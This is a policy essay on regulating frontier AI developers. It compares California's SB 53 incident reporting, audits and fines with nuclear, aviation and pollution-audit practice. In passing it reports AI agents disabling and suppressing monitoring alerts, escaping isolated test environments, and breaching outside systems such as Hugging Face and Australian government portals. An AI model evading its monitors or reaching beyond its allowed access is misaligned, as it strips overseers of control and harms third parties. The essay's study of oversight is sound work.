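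The complaint also mentions OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This fits the deception clause more closely than the Hugging Face breach does, because the target was OpenAI's own monitoring and the agents were working inside the company. Even so, OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had used deception and the catastrophic risk had materially increased.

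The Australian case shows that the length of a reporting deadline can matter. According to the complaint, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026. OpenAI learned in August of access to a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and told the government 10 to 40 days later, on 10 September. SB 53 probably didn't require a report, because the incident caused no known injury. If it had required one, OpenAI would have met the 15-day deadline only if it had discovered the access on or after 26 August. A 72-hour rule would have required a report by 3 September at the latest.

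Even a prompt report to California might not have helped Australia. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to notify the victim of an incident, and it doesn't list foreign governments among the bodies to which Cal OES may send a report. For a cyber incident, a duty to notify the victim may matter more than a duty to notify the state, because the victim needs to know quickly that an outsider has entered its systems so that it can close the gap and check what was taken.

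Anthropic was also slow to disclose incidents. On 30 July, it announced that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations that dated back to April. It is unclear how much of the delay came from failing to notice the breaches and how much from deciding what to say. A reporting deadline can shorten only the time spent deciding what to say.

### How reactors report events that harm nobody

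American reactor owners must report many events that cause no injury. Under longstanding NRC rules, an owner that declares an emergency must notify the agency within an hour. For most less serious events, the deadline is four or eight hours, depending on the type. For example, an owner has four hours to report a shutdown required by the plant's own operating limits.

The owner must then submit a written report within 60 days of the discovery. The report must explain the cause, assess the safety consequences, describe how the owner will prevent a repeat, and mention similar past events at the plant. Owners must report, among other things, any event or condition that "could have prevented" a safety system from doing its job. If an owner finds that all of a reactor's emergency pumps would have failed, it must report this even if nobody had needed them. The NRC publishes most of these notices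 and reports, so other owners can check for the same fault.

A case from 2001 shows that incident reporting can spread a warning between nuclear plants without ensuring a prompt response. Staff at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks around the tubes through which control rods enter the reactor vessel. That August, the NRC asked the owners of all reactors of the same general type how they would check for similar damage. The owner of Davis-Besse in Ohio, where a valve had stuck in 1977 much as one later did at Three Mile Island, got permission to postpone its inspection by several weeks.

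In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid. Only a steel lining about a centimetre thick still held back the pressure. The NRC then ordered more thorough inspections at other plants, and many owners replaced their reactor lids. A law written like most of SB 53 would not have applied, because no one had come close enough to harm, but reporting the damage probably prevented accidents elsewhere.

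The industry also circulates lessons through INPO, which picks out important events, sends its members recommendations, and checks during plant visits whether they have acted on them. If the NRC requires a repair, INPO can explain to operators how another plant did it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced a scale in 1990 to communicate the severity of nuclear events to the public. It runs from 0, for an event with no safety significance, to 7, for accidents such as Chernobyl. An event can reach level 3 without releasing radiation if it badly weakens a plant's defences. A 1989 turbine fire at Vandellòs in Spain received that rating. A similar scale for AI could have shown people that the Hugging Face breach was serious because it defeated several controls, without implying that it was a disaster.

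### Why near misses matter

A precursor is an event that could have led to an accident but didn't. Precursors are useful because they are far more common than accidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor has one fault a year that could start a meltdown, but only if three independent safety systems all fail. If each system fails one time in 100, there should be one meltdown in a million years. If one of the systems actually fails one time in ten, the rate is ten times higher. Nobody could detect that by counting meltdowns, but a hundred such reactors would report about ten failures of the weak system a year, when engineers expected one.

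The NRC makes a more detailed version of this calculation. Since 1979 it has estimated how likely particular events were to damage a reactor's core. It counts an event as a precursor if the chance was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in a thousand.

AI regulators can't yet calculate with much confidence the chance that a loss of control will cause a catastrophe. Models change every few months, and an agent that defeats one control may be good at defeating the next, so the failures aren't independent. A count of incidents that ended without catastrophe is also poor reassurance on its own. If each of 80 losses of control had a 3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still be about a 9 percent chance that none of them did.

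Detailed reports would still be valuable because they could show which kinds of isolated environment fail, how long monitors take to notice, and whether one company's fix works at another. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" and promised better isolation and faster intervention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A law that requires reports only after deaths or a billion dollars of damage will not cover most warnings like this.

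### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's crew.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the collection of reports in 1976. Its analysts remove identifying details before they share what they learn. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't extend to crimes or accidents, and airlines must report accidents and certain serious incidents separately to federal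 investigators.

It is hard to say how many accidents the programme has prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved in the same decades. But NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports in a typical year, which shows that people will report many near misses when they trust the recipient.

The main objections to wider AI reporting are about volume, legal risk and security. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) reported that, before SB 53 became law, the technology trade group Chamber of Progress complained it would make developers spend time and resources on "hypothetical risks". The events of 2026 have weakened the claim that these risks are hypothetical. The concern about volume is more serious. In July, UK AISI recorded unsanctioned actions in about one test run in twelve. At that rate, a developer that made 100,000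 runs would have to report more than 8,000 events, and officials would struggle to find the important ones.

A tiered system would reduce the reporting burden. A developer could report within hours if an agent reached someone else's system or disabled monitoring, and send a quarterly table of attempts that its controls stopped. Ziosi lists how to sort incident information among the choices California still has to make. NASA's experience suggests that trained analysts can manage a large volume of reports, though Cal OES would need analysts who understand AI agents.

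The legal risk is probably a greater deterrent to honesty. Bonta's complaint against OpenAI uses the company's own count of more than 80 incidents. Other developers may conclude it's safer to define loss of control narrowly, or not to count incidents at all. Under SB 53, a developer can be fined for failing to report a critical incident but isn't promised any leniency for reporting.

The FAA encourages airlines and individual pilots to report their own violations. An airline that promptly discloses a violation before the agency finds it, and then fixes the cause, can usually avoid a fine. California could make AI developers the same offer for near misses. The offer should exclude deliberate violations, cover-ups and incidents that injured people, and victims should keep their right to sue. The state would give up some fines for information it couldn't otherwise get, which seems a good exchange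 because the developer is often the only witness.

Aviation's approach to incident reporting is least helpful on security. An attacker could learn from a report how to repeat an agent's escape. Removing a pilot's name from a report hides that pilot among many thousands, but everyone in the AI industry would recognise an anonymous account of 700 agents attacking a hosting company. Confidentiality would therefore have to protect the technical details more than the developer's identity. Officials could send the details to other developers at once and publish a fuller account after the companies had fixed the flaw.

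### California's plans

In November 2026, Newsom's administration published recommendations that would bring California closer to these older systems. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends that the state expand incident reporting. The deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

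The shorter deadline would be an improvement, but it leaves a company little time to work out what happened. Nuclear owners can notify the NRC within hours because they have another 60 days to explain the cause. California should likewise require a quick notice and a later explanation. Otherwise, because SB 53 makes updates optional, the state might receive hurried two-day reports and no account of what the developer learned afterwards.

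Another recommendation resembles the nuclear practice of sharing lessons. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, Cal OES would have to investigate after each emergency shutdown order, identify lessons and update its safety guidance. Such orders will probably be rare, so there would be few investigations. The state would learn more if it also investigated serious incidents that ended without an order, such as the Hugging Face breach.

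None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work quickly with them on "full incident reporting". The wording of the new definition will matter more than the 48-hour deadline, because the deadline will apply only to events that the definition covers.

### Protection for whistleblowers

A company that conceals an incident can be penalized only if someone can show that the incident happened. When AI agents misbehave inside a developer's own systems, its employees may be the only people who know. SB 53 therefore protects some of them from retaliation.

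The protection applies to "covered employees", whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The second ground lets an employee warn of a dangerous practice before it causes a reportable incident.

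A developer can't use a contract to prevent these reports. In 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of vested shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped those terms.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Anyone who uses it receives a monthly update on the investigation, and the company's officers and directors receive the reports and responses at least once a quarter. An officer or director accused in a report doesn't receive it. A chief executive would find it harder to claim ignorance of a problem that had appeared in several of these quarterly reports.

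An employee who sues for retaliation must first show that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A court can temporarily stop the retaliation while the case continues, and the company's appeal doesn't suspend that order. Employees who win can recover their lawyers' fees.

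The main weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protection is its definition of a covered employee. An engineer who builds training software and notices that agents had disabled an alert might not be covered if assessing that risk is not part of the job. California's general whistleblower law still protects such an engineer for reporting a suspected violation of law, though this helps less if the conduct is dangerous but legal. SB 53 also leaves out contractors and former employees, whom the November recommendations would add. New York's general labour law already covers both groups, including when they report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Illinois's general law protects employees who report such a danger.

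Research suggests that employees are an important source of information about company fraud. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17 percent of them to light, auditors 10 percent and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7 percent. AI accidents differ from fraud, but evidence of both starts inside the company.

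Nuclear regulation gives employees of plant owners and their contractors similar protection, even though the NRC has inspectors at every plant. In 1992 George Galatis, an engineer for the owner of the Millstone plant in Connecticut, realised that the plant routinely moved all of one reactor's fuel into a storage pool during refuelling, contrary to the assumptions in the reactor's safety analysis. His managers resisted his concerns, and NRC staff had known about the practice for years without stopping it. Time magazine published his story in March 1996. By that spring all three of Millstone's reactors were shut down while the NRC examined wider problems there, and one never reopened.

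Whistleblowers can't replace a reporting duty, because they know only what they have seen and take a personal risk by speaking up. An employee could have reported the Hugging Face breach in time to limit the damage only if someone at OpenAI had recognised the signs that Bonta says the company ignored or missed.

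## Independent audits and on-site inspectors

Under the state laws, officials learn about a developer mostly from documents the developer has written. An independent auditor can compare those documents with the company's records and, given enough access, with the model itself. From 2028, Illinois will require every large developer to hire an auditor each year. California has so far only arranged to approve auditors, and hiring one is voluntary. Its governor's advisers now want audits to be mandatory.

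### What an auditor would do

The simplest kind of audit checks whether a company followed its safety framework. If the framework requires tests for biological risks before each release, followed by approval from a safety committee, the auditor would check that the tests came before the release, read the committee's minutes and interview some staff. This requires access to internal records but not to the model, and an accountant or a factory quality inspector would find much of the work familiar. GovAI, a British research organisation, says in its *Annual Report 2025* that it has worked out how outsiders could carry out such reviews.

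Compliance is harder to judge when a framework is loosely worded, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. An auditor with access to drafts and internal messages could have checked how OpenAI's staff understood the disputed sentence before anyone complained.

Judging whether the framework is good enough takes different skills. To decide whether a company has set its threshold for biological risk too high, an auditor has to know at which steps most people who try to make a weapon fail, and whether the company's tests cover those steps. The auditor also needs the unpublished test results and the company's reasons for choosing the threshold. SaferAI graded companies' frameworks using only public documents.

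Testing the model requires the most access. The auditor needs a version without safeguards, the computing power to run it thousands of times, and specialists who can interpret the results. The auditor also has to confirm that the company will release the same model. One method is to compare cryptographic hashes of the tested and released weights. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it almost certainly changes if anyone alters even one number in the file. If the hashes match, the model is the same. The filters that screen requests and answers are separate software, so the auditor has to check them too.

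Test results also go out of date faster than reviews of company procedures because developers often update their models. A Massachusetts Senate bill would therefore require independent evaluations of the models every four months, according to Ya Libnan's *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. Anthropic has backed the bill, and OpenAI has backed a narrower version.

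### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from relying on developers' own reports to verifying them. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly audits from January 2026 and let the attorney general see the full reports on request, according to LegiPlex.

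Illinois's audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that has 90 days to hire an auditor. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that the auditor must have demonstrated expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts of interest. In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act and assess its internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version of the report, and to send them to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

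The audit mainly checks compliance, so the auditor can report a missing topic or a broken promise but doesn't have to judge whether the developer's thresholds are too high. The assessment of internal controls may reveal more, because an auditor could find, for example, that the safety testing team reports to the executive in charge of the launch.

The audit would still have been useful in 2026. An auditor could have checked how OpenAI counted the 80 or more losses of control described in the California attorney general's complaint, and whether it had followed its own procedures after each one. Under SB 53, nobody outside the company has a routine right to make these checks.

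### California's approved auditors

Newsom signed two bills on auditing in September 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed both. SB 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors called independent verification organisations (IVOs). According to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for approving IVOs. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the tests and methods they propose to use. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing IVOs for reasons including conflicts of interest, misleading reports and lapses in cybersecurity.

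An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but its fee may not depend on the result. That rule doesn't prevent a developer from choosing a lenient auditor or replacing a strict one the following year. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and funding, but SB 813 does not require it to send them its findings about any model.

SB 813 also states that no developer has to hire an IVO, so the incentive to hire one comes from the courts. If someone sues a developer for harm that its AI caused, an audit under a standard identified through the Act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer could present a good audit as evidence that it had been careful, and the injured person could argue that the auditor had missed the problem or that the developer had ignored the auditor's advice. The audit would not automatically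 protect the developer, which seems sensible before anyone knows how good these audits will be, but also gives developers less reason to pay for one.

The other bill, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. CIO Dive reports that it includes standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The registry covers auditors of many kinds of AI systems, so most of them may never examine a frontier model. The Act scheduled the registry for 2029.

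Nine days after signing the bills, Newsom brought their deadlines forward. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for IVOs, eight months earlier than SB 813 required, and until 1 December 2027 to complete the preparatory work for the registry. California could therefore approve auditors before Illinois's duty begins, and Illinois developers could hire them if the auditors also met Illinois's requirements.

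### The November recommendations

The same order gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to make recommendations on much stronger rules. These were to address, among other questions, whether large developers should have to embed IVOs "onsite in their labs" for periodic audits and evaluations, and whether IVOs should verify companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments.

The agency has since published its answer, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. UA.News dates the report to 16 November, and the Governor of California announced it two days later. The report recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into tests, get sufficient access to the models, and send regulators their unredacted findings.

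The recommendations improve on the order's original proposal in one respect, which is that the state would set the baseline standard. The order had suggested that IVOs verify companies' documents under standards that an IVO considered adequate, so an auditor could have offered an easier standard to win business. With a state baseline, auditors could still compete on price and skill, but they could not attract clients by requiring less than the baseline.

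CalMatters described further proposals under which the state would license IVOs, revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or technical expertise, and consider assigning IVOs to developers itself. The state would also add a surcharge to audit fees to pay for CalCompute, a planned public computing service. If companies could choose how much auditing to buy, the surcharge would discourage thorough audits by making them more expensive.

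None of these proposals binds anyone until the legislature acts. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged to see the report advance the discussion of independent evaluation. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify*, which Cuéllar worked on before he joined Anthropic, also concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models. In Congress, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the office of Rep. Trahan, also uses the term IVO.

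### Embedded evaluators

The order's question about on-site auditors followed pledges by two AI developers. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same. Newsom signed the order six days after Amodei's essay was published.

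It is unclear how much either company has done since. Both later signed the White House Accord and agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December, but a yearly check of controls is not the same as having embedded evaluators. A company could show it had kept its pledge by naming the evaluators, explaining which systems they can use without asking, and letting them publish what they find. Without those details, "embedded" could mean anything from full access to permission to enter the building.

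An evaluator based permanently inside an AI company could see how the company uses unreleased models and whether managers cut a test short to meet a launch date. A yearly auditor would have to reconstruct this from records, which might not exist. The permanent evaluator also learns what is normal at the company, so unusual behaviour is easier to recognise.

An on-site evaluator would not necessarily be able to stop an accident. In OpenAI's training run of 20 September, the automated monitor probably raised its alert sooner than a person reading logs would have, but the company then took more than two hours to end the run. An embedded evaluator could have asked why it took so long, checked whether staff had authority to end the run themselves, and returned a month later to see whether the company had fixed the problem.

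### How Gujarat changed its auditors' incentives

The best evidence on how to organise audits comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire private auditors every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different arrangement, which the researchers ran with the regulator.

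The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. They made four changes for the first group:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so factories could no longer choose.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool, so they did not depend on a factory for payment.
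- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of factories soon after the auditors' visits and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' received more pay.

The old system had largely failed. Its auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Implausibly many of the reported readings were just below the limit. This suggests that many auditors had invented acceptable numbers, because honest mistakes would have made some readings too high and others too low.

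Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as meeting the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to do so. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors joining the experiment can't alone explain the improvement.

Factories under the new system also reduced their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others, on an index that combined several air and water pollutants. This was a modest average improvement compared with how widely the factories' readings were spread. The dirtiest factories made the largest reductions. They had the most to fear because the regulator could close a factory for an extreme violation.

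The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. But it shows that auditors' incentives can affect pollution as well as what they report. Increasing the number of inspections achieved much less. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four economists, reports an overlapping experiment in which Gujarat's regulator roughly doubled its inspections at randomly chosen factories, and average emissions hardly changed. Inspectors already used their judgement to target the worst polluters, so many of the extra visits were to factories where they found little worth punishing.

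The AI laws adopt few of the changes that worked in Gujarat:

| | Gujarat experiment | Illinois, from 2028 | California's SB 813 | California's November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Random assignment | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit | Possibly the state |
| Who pays | A common pool, at a fixed rate | The developer | The developer, whatever the result | The developer, with a surcharge |
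| Does anyone repeat the auditor's tests? | Yes, at random | Not required | Not required, but the state can remove an auditor | Not required, but the state sees the full findings |
| Extra pay for accuracy | Yes, in the second year | No | No | No |

A common pool would be easy to create, because a state could collect audit fees the same way New York will charge large developers a share of its new office's costs. Random assignment is less useful with so few companies. If three qualified auditors served six developers, each developer would soon get the same auditor again. But assignment would still stop a company from dismissing an auditor whose report it disliked.

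AI audits are harder to repeat than audits of factory emissions. Emissions vary, but engineers can measure them with the same instruments. A language model's answers also vary from run to run, and a second tester may choose different tasks. Suppose a model succeeds at 30 percent of a large class of hacking tasks, and two honest auditors each test it on 200 tasks drawn at random. Their results could easily differ by up to 9 percentage points by chance. A second test would therefore expose an auditor who reported 5 percent, but not one who reported 25 percent to help a client stay below a threshold. Rerunning the same tasks on the same version of the model would narrow the gap, so auditors should have to keep their tasks, settings and full records to let a government tester rerun a sample of the tasks.

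### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The NRC began stationing inspectors at reactors in 1978 and extended the practice to every plant after Three Mile Island. Most plants have two of these resident inspectors. The NRC assigns them and pays their salaries. Plant owners cover most of the agency's budget through fees, but they don't choose their inspectors or pay them directly, which are two of the features that worked in Gujarat.

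A plant's owner must give resident inspectors office space and let them go almost anywhere as freely as its own employees, once they have completed the same security and radiation training. Its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. Residents regularly visit the control room, attend planning meetings, watch repairs and safety tests, and read the operators' logs and the plant's internal records of faults. Specialists from NRC offices carry out inspections that need knowledge of subjects such as fire protection or welding.

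Since 2000 the NRC has used the Reactor Oversight Process to decide what to do with the results. Inspectors rate each finding by its importance to safety, using four colours. For many findings, the colour depends on how much the fault added to the yearly chance of damage to the reactor's core:

| Colour | Added chance of core damage per year |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
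| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

For example, if a broken pump added 1 chance in 200,000 a year, the finding would be white. The NRC uses other methods for subjects such as security and emergency planning, where this calculation makes less sense. It also uses the same colours to rate statistics that owners report, including the number of unplanned shutdowns.

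The NRC carries out a basic programme of inspections at every plant. If a plant has a white finding, the NRC does an additional inspection to check whether the owner has understood the cause. After several findings, or a more serious one, it sends larger teams and involves more senior officials. At the last stage, it doesn't let the plant operate until the owner has corrected the problems. Owners know these steps in advance, so managers can predict the consequences of ignoring a small problem.

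AI regulators can't yet make this kind of calculation, but they could use observable facts instead. A finding might be green if an isolated test environment stopped the agent, yellow if the agent reached the internet, and red if it broke into another company's systems. A developer with a red finding could then face an audit every three months rather than every year. This would be crude, but it would direct scarce auditors to the companies with the worst records.

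### What the inspectors missed at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse had resident inspectors throughout the years that acid was damaging its reactor lid. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, examined the failure in 2004.

The acid came from boron, which reactor operators add to the cooling water to control the nuclear reaction. There had been clear signs of corrosion. By 1999, staff had to change the filters of the plant's radiation monitors far more often than usual because boric acid and fine rust were clogging them. During a refuelling stop in April 2000, workers photographed rust-coloured deposits that had run down from the lid. Many people at the plant thought the deposits were harmless because dry boric acid does little damage to steel. They should have realised from the rust that the acid was wet and dissolving the metal.

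The GAO found that the resident inspectors knew about the deposits on the lid and the clogged filters. They didn't realise these could indicate a serious problem, so they didn't fully report what they had seen to NRC colleagues who might have recognised the danger. The NRC also regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer, which gave it less reason to ask difficult questions. The owner later admitted that employees had misled the agency about the lid's condition and earlier inspections of it.

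The case is a strong reason not to assume that access is enough. An evaluator inside an AI company might see thousands of alerts a week and dismiss the important ones because everyone else there does. Embedded evaluators would need outside specialists to whom they could report odd observations without having to prove that something was wrong. Evaluators at different companies should also share their observations, because a type of alert that looks trivial at one developer may have preceded an escape at another.

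Davis-Besse also shows a danger in giving less attention to companies with good records. If a regulator fails to find a problem, the company's rating stays high and the regulator looks less closely. Thoroughly inspecting a few companies at random, whatever their records, would help prevent this. These inspections would probably find less per visit, as the additional inspections in Gujarat did, but they would catch problems that the ratings did not reflect.

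One failure doesn't show that resident inspectors are useless. Nobody knows how many smaller problems they have caught early, and every American plant has them, so there are no plants without them for comparison. After the failure, the NRC trained inspectors to recognise this kind of corrosion, and it later gave more weight to a plant's safety culture.

### Who could do the work

Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that most of the researchers who could evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them. Nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector, and outsiders often depend on companies for computing power. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that Illinois's 2028 start date leaves about a year and a half to build the expertise its audits require.

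The shortage matters less for compliance audits than for testing. Suppose each yearly audit takes ten people three months. Auditing six developers would then take 15 person-years of work a year, much of which experienced auditors from other industries could do with technical help. Embedding a team of ten at each developer would take 60 full-time people, many of whom would need the skills that developers pay most for. Governments could reasonably begin with compulsory compliance audits and add permanent evaluators at the companies with the most capable models.

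The small number of developers also weakens the case for private auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with roughly five frontier labs, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a new private auditing industry. Government testers have already worked with classified information and with models that lack safeguards. But a state agency would struggle to match AI companies' salaries, and CAISSI's silence since the summer shows that government auditors can lose their freedom to publish. A state could guard against both problems by licensing private auditors and having government testers recheck some of their work.

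AI auditors have no agreed standard for judging whether a safeguard is adequate, so they have no rulebook to consult when they disagree. Accountants, by contrast, can check a company against rules that their profession and its regulators have spent decades writing. SB 813 requires the California agency to consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know which tests are practical, but they have an interest in favoring standards their employers already meet. The agency should therefore publish its reasons when it rejects a stricter proposal from the safety experts in the same groups.

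This objection applies much less to facts that an auditor can check without a standard, such as whether a company ran the tests it reported, whether it left out bad results, and who approved a release despite a warning. Financial auditors did similar work before accounting rules became as detailed as they are now. Illinois can start with these checks, and the findings would show which parts of a common standard are most urgent.

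### Secrets and soft pressure

Auditors create a security risk because they need access to some of the industry's most valuable files. An auditor who worked for several developers would also learn their research plans, as a peer inspector would. Developers have good reason to worry about this, but they can also use it as an excuse to refuse access.

Most audits don't require a company's files to leave its premises. An auditor can test a model on the company's own computers and receive its answers without being able to copy the weights. The company could log everything the auditor does. For compliance work, the auditor could read sensitive documents on site and take away only notes that both sides had checked for secrets. The company should not be able to use that check to delete a finding, so the auditor would have to be free to send disputed passages to the regulator. Illinois's law allows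 a redacted public report, and the California recommendations would give the state the full findings.

Pressure from clients is harder to control than leaks. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", CalMatters reported. This pressure comes from the need for access as well as from fees. Even a nonprofit like METR needs companies to give it early access to models, and an evaluator that loses access can't do its work.

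Financial auditing shows the risk of auditors depending on the companies they audit for income. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and in 2000 earned about $52 million from it, more than half for services other than the audit. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. In 2002, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect auditors' work. In its 2023 inspections, the board found serious deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits it reviewed. The board chooses many of those audits because they look risky, so the rate across the profession is probably lower. Still, 46 percent is high enough to suggest that independence rules don't remove the need to recheck auditors' work.

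AI auditors would depend more on each client than accountants do. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients, whereas an auditor that specialised in frontier developers might lose a sixth of its income by offending one of them. SB 813's ban on fees that depend on the result would not stop auditors from fearing this loss. They would have much less reason to fear it if the state assigned them to developers and they were paid from a common pool, and developers would pay no more than if they paid the same auditors directly.

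Even with those reforms, an auditor might not want to offend a developer that could later hire them. Someone who knows how to evaluate frontier models can probably earn far more at a developer than as an auditor. The NRC limits how long its resident inspectors stay at one plant, usually to seven years, and forbids them to own shares in the companies they regulate. A state that licensed AI auditors could adopt both rules and also require auditors to wait perhaps a year before joining a developer they had recently assessed.

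## Penalties, liability and federal preemption

Developers act on an audit finding only if ignoring it has consequences for them. Under the state laws, the main consequence is a small fine. People harmed by a model can also sue its developer, though they may struggle to prove that the model caused the harm. Congress may soon decide how many of the state rules stay in force.

### What a million-dollar fine can deter

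The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory of deterrence in 1968. In its simplest form, a company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

probability of getting caught × fine > gain from breaking the rule

SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation, according to Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* (2025). Anthropic, whose revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year according to an August 2026 Reuters report, takes in that amount about every eight minutes.

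Suppose such a company could earn an extra 1 percent of a week's revenue, or about $12.5 million, by skipping a test that its framework requires and releasing a model a week early. Even if the state were certain to find out, the company would be $11.5 million ahead after paying a single maximum fine. If the state had a one in five chance of finding out, the fine would have to exceed $62.5 million to deter the company.

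The total penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations, which SB 53 doesn't specify. If each day the model stayed on sale were a separate violation, three months could cost the company $90 million, which would be enough. A federal draft bill of June 2026 addressed this by allowing penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

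The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The table compares these maximum fines for a company with $65 billion in revenue.

| Rule | Maximum fine | Time the company takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | $3 million per repeat violation | 24 minutes |
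| Federal draft of June 2026 | $1 million per violation per day | 8 minutes of each day |
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of turnover, or $1.95 billion | 11 days |

At the EU's maximum, the expected fine would exceed a gain of $12.5 million even if the chance of getting caught were only 1 percent. Actual fines would probably be lower, because they are based on the previous year's turnover, which is smaller for a fast-growing company, and because regulators seldom impose the maximum. EU privacy law, for example, allows fines of up to 4 percent of turnover, but the 1.2 billion euros that Ireland's regulator fined Meta in 2023 was only about 1 percent of the company's revenue. A fine of 1 percent would still cost the company in the example $650 million.

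A state can also deter violations by catching more of them. Raising the chance of detection from 5 to 20 percent has the same effect in the formula as quadrupling the fine. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reported that Attorney General Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". A few of these hires could easily deter more violations than a modest increase in the fine.

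### Losses larger than the fine

Defenders of small fines usually argue that a company caught breaking the law loses far more in other ways. Research on other industries supports this for some offences. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin studied 585 American companies that federal regulators had accused of misstating their accounts. They estimated that reputational damage cost shareholders about 7.5 times as much as all legal penalties combined.

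But when Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly studied environmental violations, they found almost no reputational loss. Companies' share values fell by roughly the amount of the legal penalties. This is probably because investors and customers avoid a company that might cheat them, whereas pollution mostly harms people who don't do business with the polluter. An AI catastrophe would also mostly harm outsiders. A business that uses OpenAI's models may leave if the models expose its own data, but it has less reason to leave because they broke into Hugging Face. Reputation is therefore probably a weaker deterrent for catastrophic risk than for ordinary product flaws.

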